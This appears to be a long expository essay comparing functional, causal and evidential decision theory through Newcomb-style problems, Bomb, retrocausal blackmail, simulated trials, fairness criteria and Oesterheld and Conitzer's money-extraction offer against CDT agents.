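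The 2026 proposal for pragmatic FDT offers another defence of taking Left in Bomb, comparing the problem to a ransom demand. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, and the company can either pay $100 to recover it or refuse and suffer a large loss. The extortionist also loses something if he attacks a company that refuses, so he predicts each company's response and leaves alone those he expects to refuse. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left. A company that refuses is almost never attacked, but once in 10²⁴ times the extortionist misjudges it and it loses its data. On this account, that rare loss is part of following a good policy, and game theorists are used to policies that do badly in some cases in order to do well in others.

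The comparison makes FDT's advice less strange, but a real company that refuses may also discourage other extortionists, which is an ordinary causal benefit that Bomb excludes. If we stipulate that nobody will ever attack the company again, the case becomes Schwarz's blackmail case, where he thinks the victim should pay. Treating the problem as a game doesn't favour refusal either, because by backward induction a company whose data is already encrypted should pay. The defence itself concedes that the word "rational" doesn't settle whether we should judge the policy or the single case.

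### Is there one winning strategy?

To see how much depends on the standpoint, we can ask each kind of agent at three different times for a binding plan for the glass boxes. The plan must say what the agent will do if it sees the million.

| When the agent makes its plan | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Take one | Take one | Take one |
| After the forecast, before looking | Take both | Take one | Take one |
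| After seeing the million | Take both | Take both | Take one |

FDT, CDT and EDT agents all favor the same plan before the forecast, when the plan can still influence what the predictor does. A CDT agent abandons the plan as soon as she has made the forecast, before seeing what is in the boxes, while an EDT agent abandons it only after looking. So besides the original disagreement about whether the forecast depends on the choice, the glass boxes add one about whether to act on what the agent has seen.

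Updateful FDT takes both boxes when the million is visible, so these disagreements can be separated. Someone could accept subjunctive dependence and still refuse to take Left in Bomb. Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher in the conversation with Open Philanthropy, also treats them as separate. He thinks FDT is mostly about whether "I" refers to an algorithm or a physical object, and that most decision theorists haven't considered that it might refer to an algorithm.

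It follows that "which strategy wins?" has no single answer until we choose a standpoint. If we count everyone who meets the predictor, people who would leave the $1,000 end up richer on average. If we count only people who see a million in the box, those who take both end up richer. Schwarz makes this point about the claim that FDT agents do better: they may do worse in a given situation while being less likely to face the bad ones. (Whether wealth is the right measure of a theory at all is a further question.)

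The answer can also depend on what the person judging knows. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we would be glad to hear a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies by imagining that she faces a long-dead predictor. He would hope she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in the opaque box, but CDT if he knew and she didn't.

It isn't obvious which standpoint is right. The later one uses everything the agent knows, and is the only one from which the agent can still act. The earlier one lets the agent make a plan that it will have no reason to abandon. But Demski sees a basic problem with evaluating strategies by a prior, which is that we have to decide which prior to use and how much of the agent's knowledge to ignore. An agent that first hears about the predictor when it finds the bomb never had a chance to make the ex ante calculation, so a defender of FDT has to explain why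 the agent should follow the result anyway.

### Committing only for the future

A CDT agent might try to get FDT's advantages by committing itself in advance. Soares recommended this to his correspondent, and thinks all CDT agents should agree to it in principle for problems that begin in their future. He thinks this isn't enough, and shows why with an example from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). He calls the example retrocausal blackmail. "Retrocausal" describes an influence that runs backwards in time, although nothing in this example really does.

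A wealthy AI system faces an honest researcher who has a copy of its original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this. After he gets the code but before he decides, it can modify itself to refuse to pay.

A CDT agent reasons that the researcher's forecast comes from the old code, which it can no longer affect. If he is going to release the virus, committing to refuse will cost it $150 million instead of $100 million. If he isn't, the commitment makes no difference. So it doesn't commit, the researcher foresees this, and the agent loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein add that it might even pay $49 million to prevent the modification. An FDT agent reasons that the researcher's copy of it will reach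 the same decision as it does. It refuses to pay, with or without a modification, so the researcher never releases the virus.

If the researcher had not yet copied the system's current code, a CDT agent would have modified itself first, because this would have changed what he read. Similarly, a CDT agent that is about to be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy will bind itself to cooperate. If it is copied before it can do this, each copy will decline to bind itself a moment later, even though its preferences haven't changed. The advice to commit whenever committing has good effects therefore doesn't turn CDT into FDT, because the two still differ about any problem in which the predictor already has her information.

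Soares doesn't think this case could persuade a true CDT agent, because CDT is internally consistent and such an agent will think paying was right. He offers it to people still undecided between the theories. They may reasonably ask how often anyone will meet a predictor with such a detailed record of their earlier self. Although a program's old code can be copied exactly, nobody has a comparable copy of a person.

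### Do the theories answer different questions?

Some people, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, think the dispute over these cases is mostly about words. Christiano took this view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in a passage left out of the main recording (*Christiano decision theory excerpt*). His claim concerns updatelessness, the policy of not conditioning on what one has seen. He considers the choice between causal and evidential reasoning a separate matter.

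Christiano thinks that people who design AI systems want to know which decision procedure to build into a machine. He expects agreement on that question, because building a machine that follows CDT would have bad effects, so causal decision theorists would advise against it. He also thinks most of them would agree that they should stop taking "right" acts if they had the power to become a different kind of person. The remaining disagreement is about which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right".

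He does find one possible disagreement about facts. Someone at the cash machine might wonder whether they are really there or only imagined by the driver as she works out what they would do. People who take that possibility seriously will find it easier to pay. His own rule of thumb is to consider the effects of a decision and also the effects of other people having expected it. For example, someone tempted to reveal a secret should remember that nobody would have confided in them if they were known to reveal secrets.

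MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to decide. He thinks CDT and EDT are criteria for acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would serve an agent best over its life, so he says FDT is "not playing the same game". He proposes Global CDT, which evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected effects. Global CDT can recommend becoming someone who pays the driver, even though under it the right act once in the city is to keep the money.

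A 2026 proposal calls FDT's side of this division *commitment theory*. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail, so we could make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Commitment theory would be about how to bind our future selves to acts that are irrational according to decision theory. Someone who has made the commitment takes Left in Bomb out of loyalty to their past self, and needn't claim that it is rational. The proposal is meant to reproduce FDT's advice without its claims about rationality or about changing the past.

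This reconciliation doesn't match what FDT's founders say. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a "normative principle for action". Soares says that he would take only one of the two full boxes, without first binding himself. If other people found the extra $1,000 too tempting, he would compare them to people who lack the willpower to follow the correct moral theory. He is therefore making a claim about the act itself, and a defender of CDT denies it. Even the person who proposed commitment theory prefers a different account. They think that anyone who tries to justify taking Left as the correct decision will have to face the metaphysical questions again.

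Bentham's Bulldog accepts the division and uses it against FDT. He grants that it may be good to be disposed to refuse blackmail, but denies that this makes refusing rational once the demand arrives. In his view, defenders of FDT assume that the best disposition always produces rational acts, and they need to argue for this. A defender can answer that it is odd to call an act rational while advising everyone to become unable to perform it. But that advice is not contradictory, since a predictor can reward people for dispositions that later cost them money.

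The division also leaves some disagreement about dispositions. In retrocausal blackmail, once the researcher has the old code, the best disposition is to pay under Global CDT and to refuse under FDT. Demski mentions another case where they disagree, counterfactual mugging. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If the agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, the same disposition can only cost it $100. Global CDT uses everything the agent now knows, so under that theory the agent should not become someone who pays, whereas under the updateless form of FDT it should pay.

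## What would a simulation or a controlled trial show?

Newcomb's problem is easy to turn into a computer program, which we could run many times to see which agents earn more. This would settle some questions, but mostly ones on which defenders of CDT and FDT already agree, so it probably wouldn't settle the dispute between them.

### A program that plays Newcomb's problem

The program takes an agent, which is also a piece of code, and plays a round as follows:

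1. Describe the problem to the agent and record whether it answers "one box" or "two boxes".
2. Use this answer as the forecast 99% of the time, and the opposite answer the other 1%.
3. Put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast is "one box".
4. Restart the agent, describe the problem again, and pay it according to its second answer.

Over many rounds, an agent that always answers "one box" earns $990,000 on average, and an agent that always answers "two boxes" earns $11,000.

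Even for a program this short, the author has to decide several things that the story leaves open:

- Whether the agent can remember the first call. Without the restart in step 4, an agent that counts its calls could answer "one box" and then "two boxes", and would average $991,000.
- Whether the agent can use random numbers. Suppose it takes two boxes with probability 3/4 and draws a fresh number each time. Its two answers match only 62.5% of the time, so the forecast can't be 99% accurate. To restore the accuracy, the author has to use the same random number in both calls, and then the choice is no longer independent of the forecast.
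- Whether the agent may run the whole program to find out what is in the box. That run would call the agent again, which would start another run, and so on forever. The author needs a time limit and a rule for agents that exceed it.
- Whether the description mentions the first call. A CDT agent that knows about it may take one box in case it is the copy.

A simulation is a good test of whether a story can be implemented at all. No program can combine an accurate forecast with a choice that is uncertain and independent of the forecast, which is Wolpert and Benford's theorem in practice.

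The programmer also has to write the agents. CDT's formula needs a causal graph, and FDT's needs a graph of logical dependencies, which nobody knows how to find in general. If the programmer supplies both graphs by hand, each agent will choose what its graph and formula imply. The output then shows what each agent earns, but it is no evidence that the graphs are correct.

The two sides can accept the same code and earnings and still disagree about what a two-boxing agent that has just earned $1,000 would have earned by taking one box. The agent gets nothing if we change only its answer in step 4, but $990,000 on average if we change its code and replay the round from step 1. Both edits are valid, and nothing in the program determines which one represents choosing differently. This disagreement fits the counterfactual view.

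### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers end up richer. One-boxers have long taunted them with "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, because it was already unavailable when they chose, and that the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewarded" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

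Lewis didn't expect this to persuade a one-boxer. He wondered whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be, but decided that they couldn't. Suppose the predictor announces that she will now leave the million for anyone she expects to make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT.

- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, then taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends it and it isn't irrational.
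- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the same thing happens to two-boxing.
- If neither is irrational, she never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then $1,000 better, so one-boxing is irrational after all.

Every possibility leads to a contradiction. The predictor can't openly reward the choice that is irrational under EDT, so a follower of EDT can consistently deny that irrationality is ever rewarded except by surprise, a result that Lewis called a standoff.

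FDT gets the same protection if the forecast depends on what the agent's procedure returns in the problem it faces. An FDT agent that knows about the reward will count it in favour of the rewarded choice. A CDT agent won't, because its act can't cause the reward. A predictor can therefore tell CDT agents exactly what she is doing and still leave them without the reward.

Irrationality can sometimes pay. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimal level. Yudkowsky and Soares add a comic example, "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make the theory's followers rich by rewarding them and punishing everyone else. But Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's predictor does this. She fills the box for anyone she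 expects to take only that box, however they reach that decision, so in their view she punishes two-boxers rather than rational agents. They also think that dismissing FDT's earnings by calling one-boxing irrational assumes the point in dispute.

A defender of CDT can make the reply without calling anyone irrational. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In an example called Bluecomb, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer but wastes $1,000 every month, while Green could not have done better.

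Wells thinks the same explanation works for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans each agent's brain for some property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then richer because the predictor gives them better opportunities, and their wealth isn't evidence that they choose well. *Richness and rationality* also defends Lewis's view that the argument from riches doesn't resolve the debate about CDT.

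A defender of FDT agrees about Bluecomb, where an FDT agent takes both boxes, but thinks Newcomb's problem is different because the forecast depends on how the agent decides. An experiment could test part of this claim by changing how an agent decides and checking whether the forecast changes.

### Two randomised trials

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes an experimental approach to decision theory. A pharmacist gives patients a drug and measures its effect on a disease. Similarly, a decision theorist can change something about an agent and work out the effect on its wealth. This is usually done in a thought experiment, because the description of the problem already determines the result. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to change, with two-boxers studying the effects of acts and one-boxers studying the effects of decision theories.

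Suppose half of a large group of agents run a program that takes one box, and the other half run a program that takes two. The predictor is 99% accurate about what each agent would do if left alone.

In the first trial, the predictor makes her forecasts and fills the boxes. The experimenter then tosses a coin for each agent to decide whether it must take one box or two. Because the coin tosses are independent of the forecasts, half the opaque boxes are full in each group. Agents that take one box average $500,000, and agents that take both average $501,000. Taking both boxes gains $1,000, and would do so whatever the original mix of programs.

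In the second trial, the experimenter tosses the coin first and uses the result to decide which program to install in each agent. The predictor then examines the agents and fills the boxes, and the agents choose. Agents with the one-boxing program average $990,000 and agents with the two-boxing program average $11,000, so the one-boxing program earns $979,000 more on average.

The experimenter could also assign nothing and just watch. Greene suggests that this is the study an evidential theorist cares about, since it measures correlations. It gives the same figures as the second trial for Newcomb's problem, but not for the smoking lesion. With the figures already used for the lesion, the gains are:

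| What the experimenter does | Gain from one-boxing | Gain from not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Watches people choose | $979,000 | $979,000 |
| Assigns acts after the forecast or the lesion | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Assigns programs before either | $979,000 | −$1,000 |

The rows match what EDT, CDT and FDT recommend, in that order. Installing a non-smoking program doesn't prevent the lesion, so the agent gives up the pleasure of smoking for no benefit. Greene says that if the program did affect the lesion, the case would be an ordinary Newcomb problem.

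The second trial also answers part of Wells's argument. If the experimenter installs programs at random in Bluecomb, nobody's eyes change colour, and the two-boxing program earns $1,000 more than the one-boxing program. In Newcomb's problem, it earns $979,000 less. If the predictor looks for some property of the brain, the result depends on whether installing a different program changes that property. Wells could accept all this and reply that an agent in front of the boxes still has no control over which opportunity it received.

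Each side can object to the other's trial. In the first trial, the predictor is right about only half of the acts, so a defender of FDT will say that it no longer tests a problem with a 99% predictor. A defender of CDT will answer that a good trial always breaks the link between a treatment and its usual causes. That is why we learn more about a drug by assigning it at random than by asking who takes it. The defender of CDT can also accept that the second trial provides excellent advice for somebody about to design an agent, but deny that an agent already facing the boxes can use it.

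Greene thinks it would be odd if the most rational agents did worse than others once we remove all differences in goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. But a defender of CDT will count a full box as luck. The trials accurately measure two different effects, but they don't provide a reason to maximise one rather than the other.

The second trial doesn't always measure what FDT maximises either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two machines, a cooperator gets 3 if the other machine cooperates and 1 if it defects, while a defector gets 4 or 2. If the experimenter tosses a separate coin to choose each machine's program, cooperators average 2 and defectors average 3. If she tosses one coin for each pair and installs the same program in both machines, cooperators get 3 and defectors get 2. Both designs assign programs at random, but only the shared coin keeps the machines identical, as FDT does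 when comparing their options.

### Scoring theories over many problems

A theory might earn a lot in Newcomb's problem and little elsewhere, so perhaps we should compare earnings over a wide range of problems. Greene traces this approach to the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's examples, two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either word, so players who rely on it match half the time. Real people match much more often because most of them say "heads". Schelling concluded that the best rule we can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

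Greene calls a theory *success-first* if its defenders support it by its results instead of by axioms. To test such a theory, he stipulates that the agent's probabilities match the real chances. He needs this stipulation because Nozick's original story describes only an agent's enormous confidence in a predictor, which doesn't imply that one-boxers actually get rich. Greene compares testing a decision theory on agents with false beliefs to testing a flu treatment on people who wrongly think they have flu. He also assumes that agents have unlimited time to calculate, although he allows that for some purposes we may want to know which theory works best for slow thinkers.

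Greene applies this test to three earlier theories and isn't fully satisfied with any of them. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if adopting it would have been best at some earlier time. His rule recommends one-boxing if that time is before the prediction and two-boxing if it is after, but he didn't specify which time he meant. Edward McClennen used the time when the agent made a resolution, so an agent that learns of the predictor too late to make one takes both boxes.

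In Christopher Meacham's version, the agent follows the strategy it would have chosen from its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence, even if it never actually resolved to do so. Greene points out that if we evaluate strategies by their causal effects, the agent must then estimate, without any evidence, the probability that the prediction has not yet been made. With a nearly perfect predictor, the agent should take one box only if that probability is above about 0.001, and it is hard to see how anyone could work it out.

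Greene suggests that FDT may solve this problem because it does not refer to time. But his experiments begin when an agent can first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, he says, an experiment can test only the process that produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. An FDT agent takes one box even then, if the predictor worked out what its procedure would return. So Greene's experiments support FDT in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, but not in the version where the forecast comes before the agent's birth.

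The tournament in Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* is between the options in a single decision, not between decision theories. Each option is compared with every other, and the overall results determine which one to choose. Podgorski wants to keep CDT's advice to take two boxes while avoiding its trouble with cases like Death in Damascus. In one version of that case, the agent's friends all live in Aleppo, so dying there is worth 100, dying in Damascus is worth 0, and surviving adds 1,000 in either city. Podgorski thinks the agent should clearly stay in Aleppo, but under the repair that Joyce and Arntzenius propose, the agent is only 55% confident of staying.

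Greene reaches the same verdict on such cases by comparing results, since everyone dies and those who choose the nicer city die happier. The two approaches disagree about Newcomb's problem. Podgorski treats two-boxing as an attraction of CDT that a better theory should preserve, while Greene treats the fact that two-boxers end up poorer as evidence against a theory that recommends two-boxing.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* includes a real score table for theories. It covers Newcomb's problem, Newcomb's Revenge, in which a predictor pays people who would take two boxes in the ordinary problem, and a mirror image called Newcomb's Apology, in which she pays people who would take one. In the last two, the agent's current choice affects only the $1,000, so everyone takes it. The remaining problems simply reward agents for following a particular theory. With perfect predictors and a CDT agent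 that always takes both boxes, the scores are:

| Problem | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A million for CDT agents only | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A million for FDT agents only | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If we weight all five problems equally, FDT averages $600,400 and CDT averages $400,600. The post argues that the second and third problems are symmetrical and should have equal weights, as should the last two. The effects of these four problems then cancel, and FDT's lead comes entirely from Newcomb's problem.

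But the result depends on which problems we include. *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* counts only Newcomb's problem and an "Inverse Newcomb's Problem", which has the same payoffs as Newcomb's Revenge. On this pair, CDT earns $1,002,000 in total and FDT earns $1,001,000. The post argues that the pair is the fair comparison because we have no reason to think a predictor is more likely to reward one-boxers than two-boxers. A commenter replies that the inverse problem should be paired with something like Newcomb's Apology, not with Newcomb's problem. Both posts appeal to symmetry, but they get different winners because they pair the problems differently. In the longer table, if the last two problems have equal weights, CDT earns more than FDT when Newcomb's Revenge has as much weight as Newcomb's Apology and Newcomb's problem combined.

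The scores also depend on what the agents know. The FDT agent in the shorter contest takes one box in Newcomb's problem because it doesn't know about the inverse problem. If it knew it would face both, it would take two boxes in each, because two-boxing in Newcomb's problem would give it a total of $1,002,000 instead of $1,001,000. It would then tie with the CDT agent.

A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes an agent that seems to face a small Newcomb problem, with $1 and $1,000 in the boxes. The agent may instead be a copy whose choice determines whether the real agent gets $1 billion for two-boxing. If it gives the two possibilities equal weight, FDT recommends taking both boxes even in the small problem. So we can't work out FDT's answer to each problem separately and add up the scores afterwards, because the agent needs to know which problems it might face, and their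 weights, before it chooses.

### What makes a problem fair?

Excluding unfair problems would shorten the list. Yudkowsky and Soares informally count a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. This excludes Newcomb's Revenge, where the payoff depends on what the agent would do in another problem, and prizes for following CDT. They admit that no theory does best in every possible problem, but they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

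Greene similarly requires that the reward not depend essentially on which theory the agent uses. Newcomb's problem meets both conditions. A commenter on the 2026 score table disagrees, arguing that "useful" is a causal notion and that the predictor punishes exactly the people who choose the most useful act. But the predictor would also leave the opaque box empty for somebody who takes both boxes out of greed or habit, so her rule does not depend on anyone's reasons.

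*Problematic Problems for TDT* presents a harder case, which concerns FDT's ancestor, Timeless Decision Theory (TDT). An honest predictor announces that she has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took two. The clear box holds $1,000 as usual.

A TDT agent reasons that it will make the same choice as the simulated agent, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can also work out that the simulated agent takes one box, so it concludes that the opaque box is full, takes both and gets $1,001,000. If we raise the amount in the clear box to just under $1,000,000, the CDT agent earns almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

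In a second version, each agent may take only one of ten boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered if several are tied. A TDT agent can do no better than choose at random, which gives it a 10% chance of winning. Every other agent can work out that all ten boxes are therefore tied and the money is in box 1. Adding more boxes would make the TDT agent's chance as low as we like.

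These problems seem to pass the tests for fairness. The predictor pays all agents by the same rule, based on which boxes they take, and doesn't check which theory they follow. The rule mentions TDT only to describe the simulated agent. Yet the problems work very much like a penalty for using TDT. One commenter argues that they are unfair because every other agent knows it isn't the simulated one, and the TDT agent lacks that information only because it uses TDT.

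A TDT agent might avoid losing by finding a tiny difference between itself and the simulated agent, such as a comment in its source code. It could then prove that the simulated agent takes one box, and safely take two. But an agent that distinguishes itself from near-copies in this way may also stop cooperating with them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as CliqueBots do. Another commenter thinks the agent could use the difference here and still cooperate there, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma each agent sees the same difference from its own side. Even then, the predictor could simulate that exact agent, comment included, and the agent would lose again.

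Yudkowsky and Soares would probably want to translate the problem for each agent, as they suggest for a game that punishes people who act like a particular FDT agent. A CDT agent would then face a simulated CDT agent, find the opaque box empty and get $1,000. This seems fairer, but it turns the hard case back into Newcomb's problem, because every agent faces a prediction about its own kind of agent. A defender of CDT who already thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair has no reason to accept the translation.

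A variation from the same discussion shows why the agent that earns the most may not have made the best choice. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. Only the TDT agent does, so the box is full half the time for both agents. The TDT agent averages $500,000 by taking one box, and the CDT agent averages $501,000 by taking both. But the CDT agent earns more only because TDT agents take one box. If they also took both, the opaque box would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000.

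Wells has a different standard of fairness. He thinks we can learn about people's rationality from their wealth only when they have had equal opportunities to succeed, and that Newcomb's problem fails this test. He constructs a problem that passes it. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and an agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. The agent should take it for free, for an average gain of $1,000.

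Wells then adds a predictor, who forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box and controls a light:

| | Cheque in the box | Bill in the box |
|---|---|---|
| She forecast "free" | Light on | Coin decides |
| She forecast "pay" | Coin decides | Light off |

The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose the forecast is always right and an EDT agent sees the light on. Paying $3,000 for the box would mean it certainly contains the cheque, for a net gain of $3,000. Taking it for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the bill, for an average gain of $2,667. So the agent pays, although it could have had the box for free. If the light is off, paying means an average net loss of $3,667 and taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, so the agent also pays in that case.

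An EDT agent that foresees this prefers to pay $2,000 not to look. It then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, ignores the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. The predictor can't explain the difference, because the coin settled the contents of the box before the agent did anything.

This is a good argument against EDT, but FDT does just as well as CDT here. The contents don't depend on anyone's decision procedure, so an FDT agent also ignores the light and gains $1,000. CDT can't do worse than FDT in any problem of this kind when the agents' beliefs are accurate. If everybody has the same chance of being in each causal situation, an act's average earnings are its utility in each situation weighted by those chances, which is what CDT maximises.

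Yudkowsky and Soares's standard of fairness similarly favours their own theory. If an agent's earnings depend only on its strategy in the problem at hand, no agent can earn more than one that chooses the highest-earning strategy. FDT recommends that strategy, apart from awkward cases like the simulated TDT agent. A tournament organiser who adopts either standard has therefore largely decided which theory will win before running any programs.

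## Can bets or experience show that one theory is wrong?

An agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and finds only $1,000 is still $1,000 richer, and a defender of CDT can say that the million was never on offer. A theory is harder to defend when its followers hand over their own money when they could have kept it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that leads CDT agents to do this, and then extends it so that they are certain to lose money.

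### An offer that CDT agents accept at a loss

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer wants to make as much money as possible on average, and has no way to randomise that the seller can't predict.

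The box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong. Buying either box therefore loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), while buying neither loses nothing.

A CDT agent still buys. Its purchase can't change what is in the boxes, so it values each box by how likely it already thinks the box is to contain the money. Its probabilities that she predicted B1, B2 and neither are p1, p2 and p0.

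1. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, which has probability p0 + p2. For B2 the probability is p0 + p1.
2. These add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2. Since p0 + p1 + p2 = 1, the total is 1 + p0, which is at least 1.
3. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money.
4. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

So whatever the agent believes about the prediction, one of the purchases looks at least 50 cents better than buying nothing. Once the agent has paid, it takes its own choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

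FDT and EDT agents both decline the offer. If the seller's prediction depends on what the FDT agent's procedure returns, choosing either box would probably mean that box is empty, so buying either one has an expected value of −$0.25.

A CDT agent would think the FDT agent had missed a bargain. Suppose the seller's errors are evenly split between the two wrong predictions. When the FDT agent declines, each box contains $3 with probability 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, so buying one would seem to yield an average profit of $1.625. The FDT agent can agree that both boxes are probably full and still say that if it had bought one, that box would probably have been empty. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, but here other people can make money from CDT agents, so they have a reason to create such situations.

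### Paying to avoid the offer

One in four buyers makes a $2 profit, and the two sides disagree about how to calculate expected values. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

The seller now makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

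A CDT agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead. On Monday it treats this purchase as a future event that the seller has probably predicted, so it expects to lose $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An FDT agent refuses on Monday because it knows that it will also refuse on Tuesday.

The trouble comes from Tuesday's decision, since an agent that follows EDT on Monday will also pay if it knows it will follow CDT on Tuesday.

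CDT agents also change their minds in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has examined them, but there a defender of CDT can say that the agent has lost its influence over the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The agent's valuation of the purchase rises from −$0.25 on Monday to at least $0.50 on Tuesday only because the purchase has become its current decision.

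### What can a defender of CDT reply?

The seller needs only a small advantage in prediction, which weakens the reply that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right 51% of the time about which box the agent will take, she can lower the prize to $2.02. The agent still expects to gain at least a cent by buying one of the boxes, and she makes about a cent per sale on average. Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. The seller could also predict the agent from a copy of its source code.

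A buyer that chose its box by tossing a coin the seller couldn't predict would gain at least 50 cents on average. But a CDT agent never prefers tossing the coin to choosing the better-looking box, so it may toss only when the boxes look equally good, and an extra cent in B1 may be enough to break the tie. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. The buyer would then lose about $1 by tossing, so a CDT agent would go back to choosing a box directly.

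A more promising reply requires a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that CDT must still rank it best once the agent expects to make it. Taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test, but in the seller's offer every choice fails. If her errors are evenly split, the values are:

| The agent expects to buy | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0 |
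| B2 | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Neither | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, concludes that the agent should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT agent and has no reason to pay on Monday. Schwarz objects to the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer call orthodox, which uses the agent's beliefs from before it deliberated. In *Decision problems without equilibria* he calls it "strawman CDT". But the philosopher Dmitri Gallow comments there that people do defend the simple rule of maximising expected utility according to one's beliefs at the time. He cites Brad Armendt, whose *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* applies a plain version of CDT to cases like Death in Damascus.

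Schwarz's reply has a problem when the seller can foresee how indecision will end, because then neither a definite choice nor a state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying neither box is better than buying one, but he could also understand the view that rationality provides no guidance here. He admits that he isn't sure what to do about such problems. He wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and instructions that don't cover every case are poorly suited to that.

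Requiring ratifiable choices doesn't prevent every predictable loss either. Schwarz discusses a case from Gallow in which an agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box the agent could swap that one for, and a bill charging the agent $100 in the third.

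Suppose the agent has picked A. If it expects to keep A, then B probably contains $100, and swapping looks $40 better. If it expects to swap, then A probably contains the bill and B contains nothing, so swapping still looks $40 better. Swapping is the only ratifiable choice, so the agent swaps and ends up $60 poorer. EDT and FDT agents keep their first box and break even.

Schwarz answers much as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor expects two agents to pick A, she leaves A empty for the EDT agent and puts a bill in it for the CDT agent. The CDT agent then does as well as possible from a worse position. A defender of FDT will say that the bill is there only because the agent swaps, so the original disagreement remains.

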